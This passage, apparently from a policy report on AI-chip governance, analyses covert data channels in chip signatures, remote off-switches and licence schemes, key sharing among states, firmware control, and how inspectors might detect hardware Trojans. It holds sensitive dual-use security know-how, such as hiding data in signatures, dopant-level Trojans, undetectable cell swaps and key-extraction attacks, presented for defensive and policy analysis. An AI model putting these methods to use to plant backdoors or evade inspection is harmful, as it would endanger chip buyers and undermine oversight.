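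The trick works because some common signature methods require the signer to pick a new random number each time, so one message has many valid signatures. A dishonest signer can replace the random number with secret data. Anyone with the signing key can then recover the data from the signature, while everyone else sees a normal, valid signature. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) applied this to the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard. *Eliminating Broadband Covert Channels in DSA-Like Signatures* (Fionov and Klevtsov, 2021) puts the capacity of such channels at several bits to about 256 bits per signature.

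If a chip used one of these methods and the vendor had kept a copy of the chip's signing key, a single location reply could leak an entire 256-bit key that protects the buyer's data.

A slower version works without a copy of the signing key. The chip tries one random number after another until the signature fits a secret pattern. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes a dishonest manufacturer who seals such a program inside a tamperproof chip and leaks 10 bits of the user's signing key with every signature. A 256-bit key would leak in full after 26 signatures, within two location checks of 20 measurements each.

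The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would let a chip leak more data. Before each authorisation, the thousands of locks on a chip send out 128-bit random numbers, about 10 kB in total. Encrypted stolen data would look exactly like these numbers. One of the paper's security calculations assumes two licences per lock per day. At that rate, if every bit were stolen data, one chip could leak 10 kB × 2 × 365, or 7.3 MB, in a year.

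| Most that could leak in a year | One chip | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch licence twice a day | 7.3 MB | 73 GB | 730 GB |
| Off-switch licence once a month | 0.12 MB | 1.2 GB | 12 GB |
| Location check once a day (20 replies, each hiding 256 bits) | 0.23 MB | 2.3 GB | 23 GB |

Over a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out at most 730 GB, enough for a model with 730 billion parameters stored at one byte each. To reach that limit, the chips would have to divide the model among themselves, and the vendor would have to hide the software that did so. Stealing a few encryption keys would be far easier. Monthly licences would cut the possible leak about sixtyfold, but a stolen chip might then keep running for up to a month.

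### Closing the hidden channel

The buyer's main defence is a gateway, a buyer-controlled device that all traffic to and from the chips must pass through. The gateway can block servers that are not on the agreed list, limit the number of messages and keep a copy of all traffic. According to the implementation outline, most AI chips can't run the location check alone and need an ordinary processor to relay their signed messages. This helps the buyer, who normally controls that processor.

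O'Gara and colleagues describe an encrypted connection between chip and server, which could stop the buyer's gateway from checking the contents of messages. A location check needs a signature but no secrecy, so the buyer can reasonably insist that the gateway see every message unencrypted. The gateway does make the check somewhat less accurate, since each millisecond of delay it adds makes the chip look 100 km farther away.

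A fixed message format further limits what the chip can send. If a message may contain only the chip's identity, the server's random number and a yes or no, the gateway can reject anything extra. Incoming messages also pose a risk, because the server's "random" number could be a signal that activates a hidden function. The gateway could mix in its own random number before passing the result to the chip, so that the server's operator could not choose exactly what the chip received.

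That leaves the signature. Deterministic signatures replace the chip's random number with one calculated from the message and the key by a fixed rule, so the same message always produces the same signature. But the buyer can't check that the chip followed the agreed rule without the key, and a chip using a different rule could be just as consistent. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some forms of RSA do, would be safer because the ordinary signature check would confirm that the chip produced the only signature possible. Cryptographers have also proposed methods in which a "warden" polices the signatures. The gateway could play this role, but Fionov and Klevtsov discuss weaknesses in these methods.

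A neater way to handle the off-switch's 10 kB is to make it predictable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes an alternative lock that sends its identity and a running count of licences instead of a random number. The paper offers this version because random number generators are hard to verify, but it would also help buyers, because a gateway could predict every bit and block any message that differed. Each lock would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory to count daily licences for five years.

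A chip could still send a few bits by replying slightly early or late, or by not replying at chosen moments. The gateway could hide small timing differences by releasing all replies on a fixed schedule, but it cannot supply a reply that the chip never sent. It also has no effect on connections that bypass it.

Some military and government sites allow no outside connection. CAIS Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would let such sites use on-site audits or inventories instead. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that regulators could pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. No data would leave over a network, but a government that fears American spying would have to hand an American embassy hardware from its most secret data centres.

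## Designs that divide or remove the power to switch chips off

A gateway that blocks unexpected messages can also protect a buyer from some attempts to switch off its chips. How much it helps depends on what a chip does when no message arrives.

### Stop commands and expiring licences

A chip with no stop function keeps running no matter what commands it receives. It can still sign statements about its location or workload. An owner who withholds those statements may lose future deliveries, but not the chips it already has. Petrie and colleagues argue that chips set up only for this kind of verification give governments no new coercive power.

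Other chips run until they receive a command to stop. A careful owner controls what reaches the chip and can block that command, but it could still arrive disguised as ordinary data or inside a firmware update.

A gateway that blocks messages can't protect a chip with an expiring licence, because the chip stops working if no new licence gets through. Petrie and colleagues consider this kind of licence the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. It works even on a smuggled chip cut off from outside communication, which makes it attractive for enforcing export controls and especially threatening to a buyer.

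### The embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the most thorough version of an expiring licence. The chip has thousands of locks, or "security blocks", and each controls a small but necessary piece of its work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each lock keeps a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. The lock sends out a random number, which the authoriser signs to make a licence. The lock checks the signature and raises its counter by an agreed amount. Every operation then lowers the counter by one, and when it reaches zero, the lock blocks its piece of the work.

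One faulty part can spoil a whole calculation, so a thief would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Because the counter starts at zero, a data centre that lost power during a dispute could not restart its chips without new licences, even if the old ones had days left to run. The paper suggests making licences last for days in case a network link fails, and delivering them by satellite or on storage devices in an emergency. These measures help with accidents, but not if the authoriser refuses to sign new licences.

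The authoriser's keys are another weak point. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently, so the paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If someone stole the keys, they could license any chip that used them. The paper recommends dividing control among several parties to prevent this, but does not specify who those parties should be or how they should make decisions.

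### FlexHEG

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), proposed by Petrie and colleagues, puts a second, smaller processor beside the AI chip and surrounds both with the tamper-proof enclosure described earlier. Data and instructions pass through this "guarantee processor", which can check them against a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and block work that breaks it. The designers want the whole system to be open source so that distrustful governments can study it.

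The rules could come from the chip's owner, from one government or from a quorum of states. An owner could use the guarantee processor to bind itself, for example by ruling out large training runs for six months and proving to others that it had done so. A government could use the same processor to control every chip in another country. A buyer therefore needs to know who can change the rules at least as much as what the rules are.

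In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. A single compromised processor then couldn't falsify a check, though they warn that adding processors may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip. FlexHEG licences also suit isolated sites better than the main embedded off-switch design, because they can arrive over a one-way link that physically cannot carry data out, whereas the embedded locks must first send out their random numbers.

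Neither design is close to widespread use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a flexHEG built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older hardware in the most advanced AI work after a manufacturer started work on it. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed locks but is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all the data through it would reduce speed.

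Some people in buyer countries may welcome such chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours flexHEG-type controls under a multilateral body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is one adviser's opinion, but it suggests that some people who object to an off-switch are objecting to US control of it rather than to the switch itself.

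### Dividing a key

The simplest way to divide control is to have the chip keep a list of public keys and count signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for approving updates this way. It skips anyone who is not on the list or has already signed, checks the remaining signatures, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. The same program would work for stop commands.

A threshold signature does this with a single public key. Each holder has a share of the secret signing key, and any *k* holders can together produce one ordinary signature.

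A key can be divided among several holders using geometry. Suppose the key is 7. The designer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each holder a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require three holders, the designer uses a parabola instead of a line. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and the holders combine partial signatures instead of revealing their shares, so they never need to assemble the whole key.

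However, if one party created the key and handed out the shares, it may have kept a copy of the key. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, with each contributing a secret random number.

Buyers have a reason to prefer separate signatures to threshold schemes. Separate signatures show who signed, so a neutral country that helped disable a buyer's chips could not deny it. In most threshold schemes, the finished signature looks the same no matter who took part.

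### Five holders under pressure

Suppose five parties hold keys: the issuing state, the buyer and three neutral countries. The issuing state wants to stop the buyer's chips, and the buyer will never sign. Each neutral country independently yields to pressure with probability 0.2, a figure invented for this example.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the issuing state needs at least two of the three neutrals to yield. The chance that exactly two yield is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and the chance that all three yield is 0.2³ = 0.008, for a total of 0.104. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the issuing state needs all three to yield, so the chance falls by a factor of thirteen, to 0.008.

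But neutral countries may well not decide independently. They may rely on the same military ally, dollar-based banks and chip supplier, so pressure that moves one is likely to move the others. If the three always act as a bloc, the issuing state succeeds with probability 0.2 under either rule, and the fourth signature adds no protection. If they act as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, its chance of success under the 4-of-5 rule is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, the same as under a 3-of-5 rule with independent neutrals.

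A buyer should therefore look for key holders who are vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. Three members of one military alliance would probably protect it less well than Brazil, India and Switzerland. But the buyer may not get to choose the key holders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how states might share control of such chips, says the approvers would probably be major states or blocs. It suggests that smaller states could share one seat, which would give a small buyer a say but no veto of its own.

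The buyer can remove the risk from the shared key by insisting on a rule that requires its own signature, such as 5-of-5. But then nobody can enforce anything against the buyer without its consent, even if it breaks a treaty or sells chips to a smuggler. The issuing state might accept this from an ally, which would willingly sign a stop command for stolen chips, but would be unlikely to accept it from a rival whose use of the chips it wanted to control.

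### Renewals give power to those who refuse

With expiring licences, a key holder does harm by refusing to sign. If a renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block it. The table assumes the issuing state refuses to renew, the buyer signs, and each neutral key holder also refuses with probability 0.2.

| Signatures required | Stop command succeeds, neutrals independent | Stop command succeeds, neutrals a bloc half the time | Renewal fails, neutrals independent | Renewal fails, neutrals a bloc half the time |
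|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 48.8% | 34.4% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% | 34.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A buyer whose chips used licences would be making a serious mistake if it demanded unanimity as a defence against stop commands, because the issuing state could disable the chips by not renewing them. The 20% figure is probably too low for renewals, because a government reluctant to sign a stop command may still be willing to delay a renewal, ask for more information or blame its own procedures.

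If any one of the five signatures were enough, the buyer could renew its own licences and the issuing state could no longer switch the chips off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a compromise in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so chips stop only if all of them refuse. A buyer with one dependable ally among those states would be fairly safe, but the issuing state would worry that a rival might license smuggled chips.

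In the paper's own basic scheme, all the approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, but a majority can extend the current set if the approvers cannot agree on a new one. Without that option, a state that had secretly found a way around the limits on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. With only three approvers, however, two could still act together against the third.

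If rules are easy to extend, a state could cheat in a different way, by agreeing to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. The paper suggests keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, but it leaves the details to further research.

Under a "baseline ruleset", a chip whose licence has lapsed could still run in small clusters or run approved models, so a ministry might keep its services going even if it could no longer train a large model. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the baseline is hard to set. The more it allows, the better it protects the buyer, but the less it leaves the issuing state to enforce.

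### Whoever signs the firmware can change the rules

Whoever can sign firmware can override these rules wherever firmware applies them. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change who approves later updates and how many votes those updates need. If five governments shared the stop key but the vendor alone signed the firmware, the vendor could issue a version that bypassed their control.

Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might make even existing AI chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. A chip that had no stop function would then stop working when its licence expired.

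Carmakers face a similar problem. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) explains that a manufacturer's root key authorises the keys that sign its vehicles' firmware. Anyone who stole those keys could send malicious but validly signed firmware to a whole fleet. With AI chips, a government could get such firmware signed without stealing a key if it can order the chip vendor to sign it.

The embedded off-switch is better protected because the manufacturer builds the authoriser's public key permanently into each lock, so no update can replace it. But under the proposal, an ordinary controller on the chip could carry licences to the locks. If that controller runs firmware, an update could make it stop delivering licences, and the chip would halt once its allowance ran out.

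The rule for signing firmware therefore has to be at least as strict as the rule for stopping chips. One solution is for the chip to require both the vendor's and the buyer's signatures, and to check them in permanent circuitry. The buyer could then study each update before approving it. Many chips block a return to older firmware, so a buyer that approved a bad update might be unable to reverse it.

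Designers could go further and put some rules in code that no update can change. Petrie and colleagues originally hoped to rule out future abuses this way, but concluded that it is probably infeasible in early versions. Designers would need a precise language for writing rules and would have to define terms such as "kill switch" and "phoning home" in it, which is hard because a chip may have legitimate reasons to slow down, such as overheating. The states with power over the rules might also not agree to limit themselves.

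Flaws in frozen code can't be fixed on chips already sold. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which a brief jolt of voltage, timed for when a chip checks a signature, makes it accept unsigned firmware. If the frozen code were vulnerable to an attack like this, the buyer would be safe from the vendor's future orders but exposed to anyone who knew how to carry it out and could reach the hardware. The issuing state would lose too, because a dishonest buyer could use the same flaw to escape location checks.

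A less drastic option is to let the buyer decide whether to install updates. It can then accept repairs and refuse new restrictions, so in practice the rules can only loosen. This suits the buyer well as long as it can tell what each update contains and the vendor doesn't bundle repairs with restrictions. A vendor might instead offer to destroy its signing key in front of witnesses, but the witnesses could not confirm that it had kept no copy.

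### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip relied on key escrow to give investigators access to encrypted telephone calls. The government split each chip's secret unit key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury. Neither part was useful alone, but investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both.

The chips encrypted each call with a temporary key. Before the conversation began, the caller's chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was correct. Investigators could read the serial number, collect the two parts of that chip's unit key and use them to recover the temporary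 key.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on the test equipment, which was too slow for most phone calls but not for electronic mail. The receiving chip accepted the false block, so the user still had the government's strong encryption, but investigators who intercepted the block could not recover the key.

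A longer checksum would have made this attack impractical, but it would not have won over foreign buyers. Both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch of the same government, so they would probably have acted as a bloc. The encryption method was also secret until 1998. The government let five outside cryptographers examine it, and they reported no shortcut for breaking it, but nobody else could repeat their work. Foreign buyers could also choose rival products. American AI chips are harder to replace, so buyers might accept an escrow scheme they disliked just as much.

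### Ceremonies for the internet's root key

Shared control has worked much better for the root key of DNSSEC. The domain name system (DNS) turns internet names into network addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures leads up to this single key. ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

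Volunteers called trusted community representatives help control access to the root key. *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, from IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the root key, describes two roles. Cryptographic officers attend signing ceremonies, typically once or twice a year, and hold keys to on-site deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the signing device. Recovery key share holders keep smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the root key after a catastrophe.

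Each of the two sites has places for seven officers, three of whom can activate the device. There are also seven places for recovery share holders, five of whom can recover the backup. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists who has held these 21 positions from 2010 to 2026. The membership changes from time to time, and ICANN announced eight new representatives from four continents in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025).

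Staff from ICANN and Verisign, the company that prepares the records for signing, attend the ceremonies along with external auditors and occasional guests, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The officers watch each step and, under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, report to the internet community on how the ceremony went.

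These precautions work well against a dishonest employee, but less well against the government of the country where the ceremonies take place. Both sites are in the United States. The officers hold keys to deposit boxes, not shares of the root key, and the cards stay in the building. A government that seized a site could drill the boxes open without the officers' help. ICANN had a safe drilled open in February 2020 when a lock failed.

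In 2008, the US government published an alternative, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, which would have split the root key itself among several organisations. If those organisations had been in different countries, no single government could have obtained the key by seizing one building. A shared key for AI chips would need at least that much separation before a rival could take it seriously.

DNSSEC also depends on renewals, since each ceremony produces signatures for the next calendar quarter. If at least five of the seven officers at each site refused to take part, and nobody bypassed them, the signatures would eventually expire and computers that check them would reject genuine answers. But a root failure would harm users everywhere, including in the United States, so governments have good reason to keep the root working, whereas disabling a rival's AI chips would mainly harm the rival.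 The success of the root ceremonies is therefore only weak evidence that a similar arrangement for chips would survive a war.

Neither key escrow nor a well-run key ceremony can show that the known key is the only one that works. A chip could contain a second public key in its permanent circuitry, and whoever held the matching private key, perhaps the vendor or an intelligence agency, could command the chip even if five governments guarded the official key faultlessly. Ruling that out would require examining the chip, its firmware and how it was made.

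## Tests of whether inspectors can find hidden functions

Researchers have tested how well inspectors can find unwanted circuits in manufactured chips. The test chips were far simpler than an AI processor. Most of the studies also assumed that the designer was honest and only the factory was suspect, which is an easier problem than the one facing a buyer that distrusts the vendor.

### What an audit has to cover

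A promise of "no kill switch, no spyware" applies to anything that could stop a chip or make it send data, so an independent audit has to cover everything from the chip's design to the vendor's servers.

| What inspectors examine | What they look for | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Circuits that could stop the chip or send out data | That the factory made this design |
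| Manufactured silicon | Differences between sampled chips and the design files | That the design is clean and the other chips match it |
| Firmware | Unwanted functions in the code, and a match with the file on the chip | That the next update will be clean |
| Key storage | Who can sign, and how the vendor guards the keys | That no other copy, and no second valid key, exists |
| Vendor's servers | What data arrives and who receives it | That nothing changes after the inspectors leave |

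Keys and servers are the hardest parts for inspectors to vouch for over time. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends storing keys in certified hardware security modules, which sign messages without releasing the key. It also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key affects only some of them. Inspectors can check that a vendor does both, but they cannot rule out that someone copied a key beforehand. A server's operator can install new software the day after an inspection.

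Ansari cites a four-level scale for audits of AI companies. The top level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who created the scale judged that this level was not yet feasible.

### Changes that don't show in a picture

Laboratories usually inspect a chip by stripping it down and photographing it with an electron microscope. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, designed malicious changes that these images would be very unlikely to reveal. They altered only the dopants, the impurity atoms that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. An inverter normally turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Their modified inverter always gave a 1, although its wiring and the visible outlines of its transistors stayed the same.

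The researchers applied the method to the design of an Intel random number generator, a circuit that produces random numbers used to make secret keys. Its 128-bit output should have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The altered version's output depended on only 32 random bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The altered circuit still passed its built-in self-test, and its output passed the statistical tests published by NIST, the US standards agency. In a second design, the researchers changed the power consumption of two logic gates so that someone measuring the chip's power use could work out a secret key, while the chip's calculations remained correct.

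According to Becker and colleagues, nobody had found a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to a chip's circuits) outside academic research as of 2013. They thought an attacker's main obstacle would be learning enough about the design and its test procedures, but a chip's own vendor already knows both.

Some microscope methods do show dopants, but they are difficult to use. In October 2026, engineers from the microscope maker Zeiss and the chipmaker Infineon were still working out the best settings for one of them on a calibration sample (Johnson, Arnold and colleagues, 2026, *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration*).

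### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

The best-known practical test, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), used four real chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) processes. A smaller number means a newer process with finer features. One group of researchers made ten small changes per chip, and the other had to find them without knowing where they were.

The first group altered the design files rather than the chips, which already existed, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The group changed standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. An "added" cell was a working cell on the chip where the file showed only filler. A "replaced" cell was a working cell on the chip where the file showed a different working cell.

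The second group milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They took thousands of microscope images, stitched them together and lined them up with the design file. Software then looked for working cells where the file showed filler, and compared each remaining cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
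|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the one closest to modern hardware, where the search found only three of the six replacements. With so few cases, the true detection rate for such changes could plausibly lie anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

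Dirt caused some of the detection problems. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers hoped that a clean room, better microscopes and machine learning would help them find the changes they had missed.

### Cells that look the same

They were partly right. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images with a better method. It compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright spots, and averages many examples of each cell to remove noise. It missed none of the replaced cells, even at 28 nm.

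But the first group picked its replacements at random, and a capable attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. Five pairs had identical via patterns in the 28 nm library, one in each of the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries, and none in the 65 nm library. Most of the matching pairs at 28 nm were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and a cell that inverts it.

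To see how much damage such a swap could do, they changed two cells in a 28 nm design for a small processor. The processor then gave every program the highest level of permission. They tested this in simulation and never manufactured the chip. But its cells came from the same library, so they could tell that the existing images would not have revealed the swap.

These results apply to one kind of image. Methods that show dopants might tell some of the lookalikes apart, although Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them across a whole chip would be expensive. Electrical tests might also catch some swaps. A simpler remedy is for designers to leave out the lookalike pairs, which software can list for a given library. This would make the design only slightly larger or slower, and a buyer could make it a condition of purchase.

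### From 28 nm to current AI chips

Nvidia announced its Rubin chip, which has 336 billion transistors, in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) describes it as a 3 nm product made of two pieces of silicon, each about 800 square millimetres. Names like "3 nm" no longer refer to the size of any actual part of a chip, but the features are certainly much finer than at 28 nm.

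Puschner and colleagues examined less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. If the cells in that area averaged four transistors each, it held about 6 million transistors, so Rubin has more than 50,000 times as many. At the speed of that experiment, one microscope would need about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, to photograph Rubin's 1,600 square millimetres. Machines with many beams are faster, but finer features need sharper images, which take longer to capture.

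Little published research covers these newer processes. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from finished hardware and found only four that dealt with processes at 22 nm or below. They write that current processes "cannot be properly verified". They could reproduce key results from only seven of the 187. Their review covers academic work, and an intelligence agency or a commercial laboratory may well do better, but a buyer can't base its confidence on unpublished methods.

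X-ray imaging may eventually help inspectors find hidden functions. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that a Swiss team mapped the inside of a modern chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nm, without slicing it. The team needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and 40 hours of data collection to image a small volume. An upgrade to the machine could in theory cut that time to an hour.

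### How many chips to open

Microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes checking its own locks by auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a statistical sample of the manufactured chips.

Suppose someone has altered 1% of the chips in a very large delivery. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that *n* chips are all unaltered is 0.99ⁿ. For 299 chips that is just under 5%, so a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

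Rarer alterations are much harder to catch. If someone has altered only 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a sample of 299 has about a 26% chance of including one. To raise that chance to 95%, inspectors would have to destroy about 2,600 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would cost about $78 million, compared with about $9 million for 299 chips.

An attacker would probably concentrate on the customers it cared about. If it altered 100 chips out of a million sold worldwide, a random sample of 299 would have only a 3% chance of including one. But if all 100 went to one ministry that had bought 1,000 chips, the ministry would have a 95% chance of finding one by opening 29 of its own. A buyer should therefore sample its own deliveries and choose the chips itself, since a vendor could pick unaltered ones.

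These figures assume that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they see one. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of finding one in the 1% case falls from 95% to 78%, and they need 598 samples to get back to 95%. If they miss an alteration because two cells look identical, they will miss it on every chip, however many they sample.

Averaging has a related problem. Karadağ and colleagues note that laboratories need several samples of the same chip to correct errors from removing layers and taking pictures. That works when the samples are identical. A chip altered for one customer may be the only one of its kind among the samples, and an inspector could easily mistake a real change for etching damage.

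### A function built into every chip

A vendor that wanted a kill switch in all its chips would put it in the design. Inspectors could then sample any chip, because every chip would have the switch, but comparing the chip with the design file would reveal nothing, because the two would match. This is the biggest gap between the experiments and what buyers fear, because Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors, as did Dorschel and colleagues.

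Inspectors would have to work out what the circuits do, and the hidden part could be tiny. One lock of the embedded off-switch would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one eight-millionth of the number in Rubin. A hidden circuit that waited for a signed stop command might need no more than that.

If the vendor hands over the complete design files, including the designers' names for each part, inspectors can trace everything that can halt the chip or reach its outside connections. This takes a lot of work, but they know what each block is supposed to do. Without the files, they have to reconstruct the circuit from pictures, which gives them what researchers call a "sea of gates", millions or billions of simple, unlabeled logic elements. Software can group the gates into likely units, for example by finding those that share control signals, but Karadağ and colleagues do not expect anyone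 to automate the whole process of reading a chip soon.

Many circuits stop a chip for innocent reasons, such as overheating or factory testing. An inspector who finds such a circuit has to work out who can activate it, which often depends on the firmware.

### Rebuilding the firmware

Inspectors can check firmware far more thoroughly than silicon if the vendor cooperates. For a reproducible build, the vendor publishes the source code and the exact tools and settings that turn it into the finished file. The buyer then builds the file on its own computers and compares it with the one in the driver package. If every bit matches, the buyer knows that the published code produced the vendor's file.

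The vendor has to prepare for this comparison, because many tools insert the date or a folder name, and either would make two untampered copies differ. The vendor also adds its signature at the end, which the buyer can't reproduce and has to leave out of the comparison. Unlike photographing a chip, this check costs little, destroys nothing and covers every chip that runs the same file.

A match does not show what the code does. Someone still has to read the code, and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. The check also doesn't cover code fixed in the silicon or settings that change a chip's behaviour without new firmware. The buyer has to repeat the check for each update, ideally before installing it. Nvidia published the source code of the kernel part of its Linux driver in 2022 but kept the chip's own firmware closed, so outsiders could not rebuild the firmware, which matters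 most here.

### Open security cores

A vendor can also publish the design of the small processor that checks signatures when the chip starts. Two open designs for such a security core are OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022 for use inside data-centre chips. Ansari notes that flexHEG's designers recommend either one for flexHEG's guarantee processor.

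Nvidia's role in Caliptra does not mean that any particular Nvidia chip contains it. A buyer would need to ask which core and version are in the model it is buying, and whether the vendor has changed the core. Even a clear answer would cover only a small part of the chip. Outsiders can see how an open core checks a signature, but the vendor still holds the signing key and keeps the circuits around the core secret.

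A public design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. In their simulation, Dorschel and colleagues altered Ibex, an open processor design that OpenTitan uses. Anyone could read the original design, but the swapped cells would still have been invisible in the pictures.

### Attestation under physical attack

Nobody can take apart every chip in a data centre, so inspectors would probably use attestation to confirm that the installed chips run the firmware they have examined. Attestation works only if the signing keys inside the chips stay secret.

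Ansari reports that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs, by exploiting side effects of the processor's operation or disturbing its power supply. Ansari adds that makers of such systems generally don't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, then signed false statements with those keys. They also showed that someone with the keys could make AI work appear to be protected by an Nvidia chip when it was not.

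This is a minor worry for a ministry that owns its chips and keeps them in its own building, since it has no reason to deceive itself. It matters more to a ministry that rents chips from a neocloud, whose staff can reach the machines. It matters most to the issuing state, because a smuggler who extracted a chip's key could fake the chip's location. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, still needs research.

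### Trade secrets

Vendors have a serious reason to refuse deep inspection. The complete design files of a leading AI chip would be extremely valuable to a competitor, and the buyers most likely to demand them include governments trying to build up their own chip industries. O'Gara and colleagues mention trade secrets as a likely concern for companies. Karadağ and colleagues point out that the techniques for checking a chip for Trojans also work for stealing its design or preparing an attack on it. Some makers of reprogrammable chips already use licence terms to try to stop customers from analysing the chips' configuration files.

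The objection is weaker for checks that compare a chip with its layout, because inspectors need to know where each cell is and which cells are supposed to be alike, but not what the cells do. Puschner and colleagues published their images with reduced design files that used code names for the cell types, and Dorschel and colleagues could still use them three years later. A vendor could give a buyer's laboratory a similar file and reveal little about how its chip works.

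That would help catch a dishonest factory but not a dishonest vendor, because inspectors can't search the design for a hidden function without reading it. The usual compromise is to let them read it on the vendor's premises, as Huawei did with its source code in Britain. A vendor could also put everything that can stop the chip or send data in one small, separate block and let inspectors read only that block, but they would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip can do neither.

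### Evidence or proof

Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to be tamper-evident, like the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An owner's attack on a chip should leave traces that inspectors can find later, even if the attack succeeds. Ansari is thinking mainly of states that tamper with their own chips, and considers it implausible that even a very capable state would edit thousands of them one by one. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat because it spreads to a whole production run.

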